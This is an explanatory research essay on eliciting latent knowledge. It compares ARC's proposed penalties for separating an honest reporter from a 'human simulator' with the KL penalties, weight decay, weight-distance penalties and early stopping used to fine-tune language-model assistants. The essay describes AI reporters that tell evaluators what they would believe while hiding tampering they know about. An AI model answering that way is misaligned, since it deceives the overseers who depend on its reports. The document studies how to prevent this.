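# Do KL penalties and minimal-change fine-tuning do the work of a penalty on a separate reporter?

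## Honest reporters, human simulators and the penalties meant to separate them

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it has learned about the world, including facts that its questioners cannot check. The standard statement of the problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, released in December 2021. A system may say what it has worked out about the world, or it may say what a person in the questioner's position would believe, and these look the same as long as people can check the answers. Only honest answering stays useful once the questions get too hard for people.

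ARC put much of its effort into designing penalties, terms added to the training loss for the reporter, the part of the system that answers questions. The penalties were meant to be lower for honest answering. Today's language-model assistants have no separate reporter. Their developers train the whole network to answer, and mostly limit how far it may move from the model they started with. It is not obvious that these limits favor honest answering as ARC's penalties were meant to.

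### The vault and two ways to answer

Christiano and colleagues imagine a security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The actuators are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI's main component is a predictor, a neural network that takes in the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. A search procedure runs many candidate sequences through the predictor. People, or a model that has learned their judgement, rate the predicted videos, and the vault carries out the sequence with the best rating.

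People rate the videos rather than the events themselves. One candidate may let a thief swap the diamond for a copy, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, and its video will look perfect. But a predictor that gets this video right must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation, since the tampering is why the video looks as it does. So Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a second output head that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, so that people can label the right answer with confidence. They hope the reporter will keep answering well in scenes that nobody can judge.

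To show how this might fail, they suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a graph in which each variable depends probabilistically on the variables that point to it. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's net has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". One reporter that training could produce, the direct translator, answers from what the predictor represents as true. It searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. After a theft that leaves no trace on camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that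 it is safe. Researchers still use both terms, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies them to language models.

If every training label is correct, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on the training scenes. They therefore have the same loss, which measures how far a reporter's answers are from the labels. Gradient descent, which adjusts the reporter's weights to reduce the loss, could produce either one. Wrong labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes, while the direct translator's loss increases when it contradicts them. ARC mostly set this problem aside, reasoning that a method that reliably favoured the direct translator on correct labels would probably still work with a few errors.

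Better labels do not obviously help either. If the person who planned the tampering supplies the label, a reporter can still match it by simulating a more thorough human, one who checks for every trick a person could have thought of. The reporter can also simulate labellers who know more about the world, if AI assistants teach them. Its answers go wrong only later, on tampering that exploits something even these people do not understand.

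Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into a theorem. They consider an evaluator who never errs in training but would err in some situation outside it, and a training strategy that is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally on the training situations. Such a strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. If the evaluator's training feedback contains mistakes that an agent can learn, every optimal agent simulates the evaluator. The proof assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the problem remains even when their concepts need no translation.

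That theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but its "may" leaves open how likely an honest reporter is. It also covers only "indifferent" training methods, so it doesn't apply to a method with a built-in preference between equally accurate reporters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had reached much the same conclusion by informal argument. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, its announcement of a public contest, ARC advised entrants that the loss probably needs a term that depends on the model's structure and not merely on its behaviour.

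### Charging the reporter

ARC's penalties share one form. Training minimises

loss on the questions + λ × penalty on the reporter,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts (0.1 in ARC's pseudocode). Both reporters have the same loss on the questions, so whichever has the lower penalty should win.

The simplest idea is to penalize complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world, including every concept and the relations among them. A direct translator needs only a recipe for finding each human concept inside the predictor, which seems simpler. In the pseudocode of Christiano and colleagues, the penalty is the squared L2 norm of the reporter's parameters, ‖θ_reporter‖² (the sum of the squares of all its weights). They say in a footnote that this is "probably not the most realistic strategy" and would need attention to the architecture. They also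 list early stopping (ending training before the loss reaches its minimum) and weight decay (pulling every weight towards zero) as penalties of this kind. They don't choose among them because they think one counterexample defeats essentially all of them.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. The length of the human simulator depends only on the size of the human's model, but the length of the translator also depends on the predictor and has no obvious limit. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, a translator that reports how many people are in the room has to work through every layer of description between fields and people. With a large enough predictor, the translator is longer than the simulator, even if the reporter only has to answer one narrow kind of question.

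ARC worked through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. The humans in the example see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or glide. A direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the patterns. A human simulator must store only how the objects behave, and that description grows more slowly, so the simulator is shorter when the objects are big enough.

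A penalty on running time might favour the direct translator, because the human simulator has to do inference in the human's net to answer even one question, while the translator can look up conclusions that the predictor has already computed. That advantage might grow as the predictor does. But translating takes time too. In a net of 10^13 variables, answering almost any question could mean consulting a great many of them. Inference in the human's net may also be fast, at least on the questions that occur in training. Very hard inference problems, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, would probably be too hard for both reporters and so favour neither. For the penalty to work, somebody would have to find training questions that take a lot of computation for a simulator and little for a translator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that such a dataset exists, and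 found this penalty more promising than the complexity penalty.

Another proposal penalizes the reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation it relies on. The predictor computes the predicted video last, and a human simulator needs that video, whereas a direct translator could read the diamond's position at an earlier stage. The reporter chooses which internal values to read, and the penalty covers all the computation that went into producing them, plus the reporter's own running time. Without this second part, the reporter could read the raw inputs and redo everything itself. The counterexample is a careful robber who first rigs the camera to show a safe diamond forever, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Rigging the camera settles what people will believe before it is settled whether the diamond will be stolen, so a reporter trained to rely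 on as little computation as possible can stop reading at that point and answer "safe".

A less intuitive penalty applies to reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator depends on the details of one predictor's internals, so rearranging them turns its answers into gibberish. A human simulator depends only on how the predictor encodes video, so it works with almost any predictor. To measure this, ARC's pseudocode runs a second optimisation that looks for the simplest predictor with which the reporter's answers would still look plausible to a human. The penalty grows with the gap in complexity between the real predictor and that one. But a human simulator can include a description of the real predictor, spot-check it before each answer, and output nonsense whenever the check fails, so that it works with exactly one predictor. The description adds some parameters,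 though not many if the predictor follows from a few simple laws applied repeatedly, as a simulation of physics would.

The last of ARC's penalties compares answers across many scenes. Suppose an innocuous-looking action X in fact helps to corrupt the camera. The predictor gives tampering a 49% chance after X, the human gives it only 1%, and both give a 1% chance that the vault really stops the thief. The diamond will therefore look safe about half the time. The human simulator explains those videos using the human's assumptions, which make tampering and a real rescue equally likely, so it reports each about 25% of the time and almost never both together. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, without this negative correlation. One could penalise the correlation, but a bad reporter could then learn to fake the expected pattern, and ARC thought this might remain easier than translating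 from a sufficiently large predictor. ARC called its argument on this point "very far from watertight".

These counterexamples show that a penalty cannot guarantee honesty, but they provide little evidence about how it would do on an actual network. In ARC's method, a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for any coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues grant that the stack of physical theories in their complexity example is not particularly realistic. When asked what they would do if handed a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they said they would train many reporters under different mixtures of these same penalties, and distrust any plan if even one reporter mentioned tampering.

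The contest drew 197 proposals in early 2022 and paid out $274,000. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, most entries explored approaches ARC had also considered, and the new penalties among them met new counterexamples:

- Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary even where the footage is identical, as a direct translator's would. A human simulator can use the predictor's internal state as a random seed and vary its answers arbitrarily.
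- Others would penalise a reporter that resembles, or is easy to turn into, a model of human behaviour. A scrambled human simulator passes this test, and can still be simpler than a translator.
- Sam Marks proposed that answers should change only a little when the world does, with closeness measured in the predictor's internal state. But a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences, where inserting a "not" is a tiny change with large consequences.

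One family of entries resembles what happens in assistants. The proposal is to train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter for each, instead of learning a single reporter for a huge predictor. The penalty applies only to the difference between one reporter and the next. For a simple enough predictor, direct translation may well be the simplest way to answer. If so, the series starts out honest, and at every later step a small repair to an honest reporter should incur a smaller penalty than replacing it with a human simulator. The Alignment Research Center noted that this resembles a common optimistic view among machine-learning researchers, that a system honest early in training will stay honest because doing so takes only small updates.

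The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, unrelated way of predicting. In the Game of Life, it might start by tracking gliders and other objects, and later begin to track single cells as well. An honest reporter then needs a second dictionary all at once, no matter how little weight the new method has at first. If that dictionary is longer than a human simulator, the smallest update is to add a simulator for the new part. The resulting reporter is honest about only part of the predictor's knowledge.

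### Assistants without a separate reporter

Developers train a language-model assistant in stages. In pretraining, a network with billions of adjustable weights learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. To do this well, it has to learn a great deal about the world, and also about what people believe and how they write when they are mistaken. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A person, a second model that has learned people's preferences, or an automatic check scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

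In ELK's terms, the pretrained model is the predictor, but the reporter is harder to identify. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that forecast text, throughout the network, and produces a single network that answers questions. One can call the computation that turns knowledge into answers the reporter, but it has no separate parameters, θ_reporter, to square and sum. Summing over the whole network would mostly penalize the predictor's knowledge. Penalizing running time doesn't help either, because a standard network of this kind sends every token through the same layers with about the same amount of computation, whether those layers are translating or simulating. Some fine-tuning methods train only a small set of added weights, but these change how the existing layers compute, whereas ARC's reporter only read the layers' results.

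Researchers can attach a separate reader to a language model. *LatentQA* (2024) trains a second language model to answer questions about the internal activations of the first, which makes the second model a reporter in ARC's literal sense. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and found that simple probes on the middle layers could still recover the correct answer. A developer could penalize such a reader for its size, as ARC imagined. But these readers are research tools, and when someone asks an assistant a question, the reply comes from the fine-tuned network itself.

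The ELK problem does carry over, because the formal statement by Christiano and colleagues requires only a network that does its original task about as well as before and can also answer questions, and it explicitly allows fine-tuning as the method. They also remarked that as language models become harder to understand, it will be less clear whether the models are explaining their own beliefs or predicting what a human would say. Christiano's earlier post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, started from something closer to an assistant, a single AI that learns a task, such as making money, and learns to answer questions at the same time. If it buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger. Christiano calls the honest outcome the "intended policy". The alternative, the "instrumental policy", gives whatever answers earn a low loss, and the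 human simulator is the version of it that predicts human answers.

Developers of assistants do have several ways to limit how much training changes a model. The best known is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model, either the pretrained model or an assistant already tuned from it. A weight-distance penalty grows as the weights themselves move away from their starting values. Developers also use weight decay and early stopping.

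ARC's own list of complexity penalties includes these last two, but ARC meant them for the reporter alone, so an assistant trained with them does not necessarily have the penalties ARC wanted. A new reporter starts untrained, so shrinking its weights or cutting its training short keeps it simple in absolute terms. An assistant starts fine-tuning as a complete predictor. Weight decay then acts on everything it has already learned, and early stopping keeps it near a model that already predicts human writing very well. In an assistant, such a limit therefore favors staying close to the pretrained model more than being simple, and it is an open question whether the direct translator or the human simulator is closer to that model.

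People disagree about whether limiting change during fine-tuning favours an honest reporter. Some expect it to, because they think the pretrained model already represents what is true and needs only a small change to put it into words. Christiano's post reports that a large share of the optimists he had talked to in machine learning expected smart enough models to generalise honestly, though not necessarily because of any penalty. Others expect the limits to favour a human simulator, because the pretrained model has already learned to predict people and fine-tuning can reuse that ability. A third group holds that the limits cannot separate the two. If both reporters give the same answers throughout training, a penalty on outputs is the same for both, and there may be no reason to expect a penalty on weight changes to consistently favour either one.

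## How KL penalties, weight decay and early stopping constrain a whole network

How far fine-tuning has moved a model can be measured by the change in the text it writes or in its weights, and the two measures can give different rankings. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes thousands of weights but leaves every output the same. Slightly changing a few sensitive weights can alter the answers to many questions. A KL penalty is zero for the swap and may be large for the small change, while a penalty on distance between weights can easily be larger for the swap.

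### The KL penalty

The KL penalty came into wide use through preference fine-tuning, where the developer has no formula for good text and has to learn one from people's choices. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million weights. They trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four samples, a reward model learned to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning then pushed GPT-2 towards text with a high predicted reward. Rewarding cheerfulness alone would have produced incoherent text, so they subtracted a second term, following earlier work by Jaques and colleagues:

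R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and r the reward. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives this answer, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for it. Averaged over answers that the model in training writes itself, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

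Training therefore maximises E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), averaged over the training prompts. The divergence is zero only if the two models assign the same probability to every answer. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty, none of which was honesty. It keeps the model's answers varied, and it stops the model from producing text so unlike the reward model's training data that the predicted rewards mean little. In the style tasks it was also part of the task itself, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reference model in those tasks was GPT-2 fine-tuned on a collection of books, not the raw pretrained model.

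The size of β is a poor guide to how far a model will move from the reference model. Runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at very different divergences, so for some experiments Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hit a target, 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text. These targets allow large changes in behavior. Suppose a fraction p of the reference model's answers have some property. A model that gives only those answers, in the same relative proportions, has a divergence of log(1/p), the smallest divergence possible for a model that gives only such answers. Six nats is therefore enough for a model to give only a kind of answer that the reference model gives once in 400 tries, and ten nats is enough for a kind it gives once in 22,000.

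### Why the optimum is a Bayesian update

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, leave out x and write the objective as a sum over all possible answers:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − β log (π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the reference model's answers according to their reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

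The constant Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log (π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put this into J(π), and π_ref cancels:

J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*, so π* maximizes this objective.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. In their derivation the reward is never positive, so exp(r) lies between 0 and 1 and can stand for a probability. For example, if r is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then π* is the reference model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive. A smaller β gives the evidence more weight, and setting β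 to 0.1 has the same effect as counting the same evidence ten times.

They contrast this with training on reward alone, where the best policy puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. They argue that the method works only because of the penalty, and that it also happens to fit the description of reinforcement learning.

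For honest answering, the useful consequence concerns the odds between two answers a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] · exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β]

A reference model might answer "safe" nine times as often as "stolen" when asked about the vault. If both answers earn the same reward, the optimal model keeps those odds. If "stolen" earns 0.5 more and β is 0.1, its odds grow by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and the optimal model answers "stolen" about sixteen times as often as "safe". Nothing in the formula refers to truth, so a preference for true answers has to come from the reward or the reference model. Where labellers cannot tell the answers apart, it has to come from the reference model.

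This result does not fully describe actual training. The formula treats every prompt separately, while a network uses the same weights for all of them and may be unable to represent π* exactly. The formula also covers only the training prompts. The model's answers to other prompts depend on how its weights generalise, which the penalty does not measure. Optimisation may also stop before reaching the optimum. After two million continuations, the models of Ziegler and colleagues were still well below the estimated optimum, though more training closed most of the gap. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account does not yet explain why, in other researchers' experiments, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

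Developers can also limit the divergence without an explicit penalty. They may stop training once the KL reaches a threshold, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Ziegler's team used, restrains how far the output distribution moves at each step. Training on the model's own samples may also favour a low KL. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) counts the threshold and PPO's restraint as implicit KL regularisation, but doubts that the theorem about convergence to a Bayesian posterior holds for either. Developers mostly use the explicit penalty and early stopping together. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) reports that the penalty is by far the most popular guard against drift, but that no guard suffices over a long enough run, so developers stop training before the drift becomes catastrophic.

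### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence is not symmetric. The penalty uses KL(π‖π_ref), usually called the reverse KL, which averages over what the new model writes. The forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over what the reference model writes.

Suppose the reference model gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and fine-tuning removes the rare answer completely. The reverse KL is log(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats. The forward KL is infinite, because the new model gives zero probability to an answer the reference model sometimes gives. Now suppose fine-tuning instead raises an answer's probability from one in a million to one half, with the rest still going to the common answer. The reverse KL is about 6.2 nats and the forward KL about 0.7.

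The usual KL penalty is large for adding behaviour that was very unlikely and small for removing behaviour that was merely uncommon. If a pretrained model contradicts popular belief in only one of a hundred answers, removing the contradictions adds a hundredth of a nat to the penalty, while making the model contradict popular belief every time adds 4.6 nats. The same asymmetry helps honesty if honest answers are the common ones.

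Pretraining uses the forward direction. Korbak and colleagues point out that ordinary supervised training minimises the divergence from the data to the model, so the model must give some probability to everything people write, including mistakes. They also describe generative distributional control, a fine-tuning method that applies the forward direction to a target like π* and gets results comparable to those of the usual penalty.

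### Weight decay

The classic form of weight decay adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where w is the list of all the weights and λ sets the strength. The gradient of this term is λw, so each step of plain gradient descent subtracts a small fraction of every weight.

Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides its pull as well, and weights with large gradients decay less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the penalty and true decay, which are equivalent in plain gradient descent, therefore differ under Adam. Their variant, AdamW, shrinks the weights directly:

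w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η × (Adam's update)

where η is the learning rate, which scales every step. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) has the same update, with the shrinking factor 1 − ηλ as a quantity of its own.

In fine-tuning this factor is extremely close to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical decay for training language models, and a learning rate of 0.00001 is ordinary for fine-tuning (Ziegler's team used between 0.000007 and 0.000014). Each step then multiplies the weights by 1 − 0.000001. After 1,000 steps the factor is

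(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1000 ≈ 0.999

so decay has shrunk the weights by about 0.1%. Halving them would take almost 700,000 steps. The style runs in Ziegler's experiments were longer, with roughly 7,800 updates, and even there a decay of 0.1 would have removed only about 1%. Pretraining is different. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and 100,000 steps, the same decay would reduce a weight that receives no other updates to about 5% of its starting value.

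Shrinking the weights by 0.1% seems unlikely to determine whether training produces an honest reporter or a human simulator. Weight decay also works against minimal change, because it pulls the weights toward zero and away from their pretrained values.

### Penalising distance from the starting weights

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, made this objection to weight decay and proposed to move the centre of the penalty. Their version, L2-SP (for "starting point"), is

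(α/2)‖w − w⁰‖²

where w⁰ holds the pretrained weights and α sets the strength. New layers have no pretrained values, so these still decay to zero. They tested the idea on image classifiers that had learned to recognise either objects or scenes, and that then had to classify dog breeds, indoor scenes or a different set of objects from fewer examples. Every variant with the pretrained weights as its centre did better than ordinary weight decay.

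Staying close to the starting weights helps only if those weights suit the new task. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) found the same improvement on one of the original object datasets, but L2-SP did worse than ordinary decay on datasets chosen to be unlike the pretraining images. A mixture usually worked best on those datasets, keeping the lower layers near their old values and letting the upper ones specialise. These results concern accuracy on images, and they don't show which way of answering questions is closer to a language model's starting weights.

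L2-SP treats all weights alike, although some matter far more to the output than others. Li and colleagues also tried a version that multiplies each squared change by an estimate of the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the output probabilities are to that weight. This connects the penalty to the KL penalty. For a small change Δ in the weights,

KL ≈ ½ Σ_ij F_ij Δ_i Δ_j

where F is the matrix of Fisher information. Close to the reference model, then, a KL penalty is itself a squared distance between weights, with each direction weighted by its effect on the output. Noukhovitch and colleagues note the similarity between the two families. They still differ in the data behind F, because Li's team estimated it on the original pretraining task and a KL penalty depends on the fine-tuning prompts. A change that affects only other prompts is free under the KL penalty.

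Low-rank adapters are another limit on change, since they restrict each layer's update to a few directions.

### Why early stopping acts like a distance penalty

Early stopping limits change without adding anything to the loss. Gradient descent starts at the pretrained weights and takes small steps, so a short run cannot move the weights far. For a simple loss, one can work out exactly how early stopping compares with a distance penalty, and *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) contains a version of the argument.

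Take a loss shaped like a bowl, with its minimum at w*:

L(w) = ½ Σ_i s_i (w_i − w*_i)²

The curvature s_i is large if the loss depends strongly on weight i. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining gap between w_i and w*_i by 1 − ηs_i. After t steps, as long as the steps are small enough not to overshoot, the weight has moved by

w_i − w⁰_i = [1 − (1 − ηs_i)^t] (w*_i − w⁰_i)

Compare this with training to the end under a distance penalty. Setting the derivative of L(w) + (α/2)‖w − w⁰‖² to zero gives

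w_i − w⁰_i = [s_i/(s_i + α)] (w*_i − w⁰_i)

In both cases the bracket is the fraction of the way that the weight travels. For small s_i the first bracket is about ηt·s_i and the second about s_i/α. They match if

α = 1/(ηt)

so early stopping acts like a distance penalty whose strength is one over the learning rate times the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, α is 100. Training twice as long halves it. For large s_i both brackets are close to 1, and neither method holds the weight back much.

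The match is only approximate in between. Where the curvature equals α, early stopping moves the weight 63% of the way and the penalty moves it 50%. At ten times that curvature, early stopping moves it almost 100% of the way and the penalty 91%. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, showed that no choice of penalty strength makes the two agree for all curvatures. They also proved that in least-squares regression, the expected error of early stopping in estimating the true coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of the matching penalty. Their results assume that the weights start at zero, but they also apply to weights that start at w⁰ if every weight is measured from w⁰.

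The likeness is weaker for losses that are not quadratic. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) considered any smooth, convex loss (roughly, one with a single valley). If penalty strength is matched to training time in the same way, the two solutions lie in directions at most 45 degrees apart, as seen from the starting point, and their distances from that point differ by a bounded factor. But they give an example with two data points where the gap between the solutions grows without limit as training continues.

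The loss of a language model is not convex, and Adam, unlike plain gradient descent, divides gradients by their typical size. A weight therefore usually moves by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 can move it by about 0.01, whatever the curvature of the loss. Early stopping still keeps the model near its starting point, but the formula 1/(ηt) is only a guide to how strongly.

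Christiano had used the same approximation in 2021, while working on how to make honest answering easier to learn than predicting human answers. He suggested thinking of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a sample of the data, as regularised regression with the L2 distance from initialisation as the regulariser. The only difference he mentioned was that SGD linearises the loss. If the gradient g stayed the same throughout training, t steps with learning rate η would move the weights by −ηt·g from their initial values w⁰, to the point that minimises g·w + (1/(2ηt))‖w − w⁰‖². Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model, so it gives some preference to solutions near that model even if the developer adds no penalty.

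### Distance as a number of bits

ARC's complexity penalty was a proxy for the length of the reporter. For an assistant, the corresponding quantity is conditional description length, the number of bits needed to specify a procedure given the pretrained model. For example, a program that writes fluent French is very long if specified from scratch, but specifying "answer in French" takes only a few more bits when the pretrained model already writes French and English.

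A distance penalty approximates this quantity. In coding theory, the best code for messages with known probabilities spends −log₂ p bits on a message of probability p, so likely messages get short codes. Suppose the sender and the receiver both have the pretrained weights, and expect each fine-tuned weight to follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on its old value, with standard deviation σ. Sending the new weights then takes

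‖w − w⁰‖² / (2σ² ln 2) + constant

bits. The constant depends on how many weights there are and how precisely the sender states them, and is the same for every candidate, so only the squared distance matters in a comparison. Li and colleagues mention this reading when they note that their penalty can act as the logarithm of a prior. If the training loss is also a negative log probability, the penalty strength α corresponds to 1/σ². Ordinary weight decay is the same code centred on zero, for a receiver who has never seen the pretrained model.

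With σ at 0.001, encoding a move of 0.001 in one weight takes about 0.7 bits, and encoding the same move in a million weights takes about 720,000. Encoding a move of 1 in a single weight also takes about 720,000 bits. Yet that last change can be described in one line that names the weight and the amount, and so can the million small changes if they follow a simple rule. The Gaussian code cannot use such patterns to shorten the description, so squared distance can greatly overstate the true conditional description length. No general procedure can compute the shortest possible description, so anyone who argues from bit counts has to estimate them.

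A KL divergence can also be measured in bits. It is the average number of extra bits per answer needed to encode the fine-tuned model's text with a code designed for the reference model. Two networks that write the same text by different methods have the same KL divergence from the reference model, so it is a poor stand-in for the length of a reporter.

Even conditional description length differs from what ARC wanted to measure. ARC's reporter could read the predictor's internal values, and its length did not include the computation that produced them, so that length was already conditional in a sense. But the reporter could not run the predictor's procedures on a new problem. Fine-tuning can redirect any procedure the pretrained model contains, including whatever it uses to predict what people will write, and conditional description length counts only the change needed to redirect it. Much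 of the disagreement over whether small changes favour honesty is about how large this change would be for each of the two reporters.

### How the constraints compare with ARC's penalties

Three of ARC's penalties have no real counterpart among the constraints on assistants: the penalty on a reporter's running time, the penalty on reporters that would work with many different predictors, and the penalty on how much of the predictor's computation a reporter relies on. Christiano and colleagues compared the last to attaching a question-answering head to every layer of a network and preferring the heads on earlier layers, but an assistant always answers from its last layer.

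That leaves the complexity penalty and the consistency penalty, and the resemblance to each is partial.

| Constraint | What it measures | Closest ARC penalty | Where the likeness stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | How much likelier the model's own answers are under the fine-tuned model than under the reference model, on training prompts | Consistency penalty, which also looks only at answers | ARC compares a reporter's answers with one another across scenes; the KL penalty compares them with the reference model's answers |
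| Weight decay | Squared size of all the weights | Complexity penalty, which has the same formula | It covers the predictor's weights as well as the reporter's, and shrinks them by only about 0.1% in a typical fine-tuning run |
| Weight-distance penalty | Squared distance from the starting weights | Complexity penalty, especially the contest version that covers only the difference between one reporter and the next | Changes to the predictor also add to the cost, and reusing a procedure the model already has may cost very little |
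| Early stopping | Nothing directly; it limits how far the weights can travel | Complexity penalty, since ARC lists early stopping as one form of it | A short run keeps ARC's untrained reporter simple, but it keeps an assistant similar to the pretrained model |

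## The view that small changes favour honest answers

The optimists Christiano described in 2021 argued that a model that can do a difficult task already represents the relevant facts, and that a model that can hold a conversation can already put such facts into words. To answer as well as it can, the model then only has to connect the two abilities. Gaming the labels seems more complicated, since the model has to predict what the labellers will accept and give that answer instead.

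Christiano and colleagues found this view plausible at first sight, because a predictor has to understand a scene to forecast it, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer questions. They also noted that the view depends on some limit on training. Without one, a reporter could answer correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana" to everything, and training on labels collected in 2021 would not penalise it. They expected any realistic regularisation to rule out such a reporter.

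An optimist can treat the human simulator as a subtler case of the banana rule, because it answers truthfully except where people would be fooled. But one could equally say that the human simulator always gives the human's answer and the honest reporter makes exceptions. Which description is simpler depends on the procedures a model already has.

### The argument in bits

Conditional description length makes this view precise by counting only what fine-tuning must add to the pretrained model. Textbooks, encyclopedias and expert answers contain many true statements, so a model that predicts them well probably has some way of producing true statements. If so, fine-tuning only has to select it. On this view, the model has no ready-made procedure for pleasing a particular group of raters. Training would have to build one that identifies the raters, predicts what they would conclude from the same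 evidence, and gives their conclusion whenever it differs from what the model represents as true. Opponents dispute how much training would have to add, since pretraining already teaches a model to predict what people write.

Suppose that honest answering takes 20 bits and pleasing the raters takes 50. An ideal code gives a procedure of k bits a prior probability proportional to 2^−k, so honest answering starts out ahead by

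2^50 / 2^20 = 2^30

or about a billion to one. If both procedures fit the labels equally well, that lead never shrinks. Nobody has measured either number for a real model, but the example shows what a limit on change is supposed to do. A short run at a low learning rate can redirect an existing procedure, but it has little room to build a complicated new one.

### Fine-tuning as selection

The argument therefore depends on fine-tuning mostly choosing among things the pretrained model can already do. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, tested a version of this idea by combining models of different sizes. They started from the result that the optimum of the KL-penalised objective is a reweighted reference model. The ratio between a fine-tuned model's probabilities and its pretrained model's probabilities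 then captures what fine-tuning changed, and one can apply a small model's ratio to a large pretrained model:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref,large(y|x) · π_ft,small(y|x) / π_ref,small(y|x)

In their example, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small fine-tuned model answers with a place, as it should, but lacks the information to pick the right one. The large pretrained model has that information, but could just as easily continue with his year of birth. Combining the two models gives the right city.

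They ran this "emulated fine-tuning" on three families of models, with 512 prompts, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 grade the replies. Small-scale fine-tuning on top of large-scale pretraining achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a large fine-tuned model shows over a small one. The reverse combination, large-scale fine-tuning on top of small-scale pretraining, mostly made replies more helpful.

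The formula itself is no evidence for selection, because one can write any fine-tuned model as a reweighting of its pretrained model. The transfer between sizes is more informative. A small model's fine-tuning cannot contain facts that only the large model knows, so it must have taught something general, such as answering the question that was asked, which fits the idea of a short addition. But a model that repeats what well-informed people believe would also become more accurate with a larger pretrained model. GPT-4 could also grade only the facts that it could judge itself. Even on those, crowd workers agreed with it only 61% of the time about whether a reply contained an error, although Mitchell and colleagues mostly agreed with GPT-4 when they checked a sample of the disagreements.

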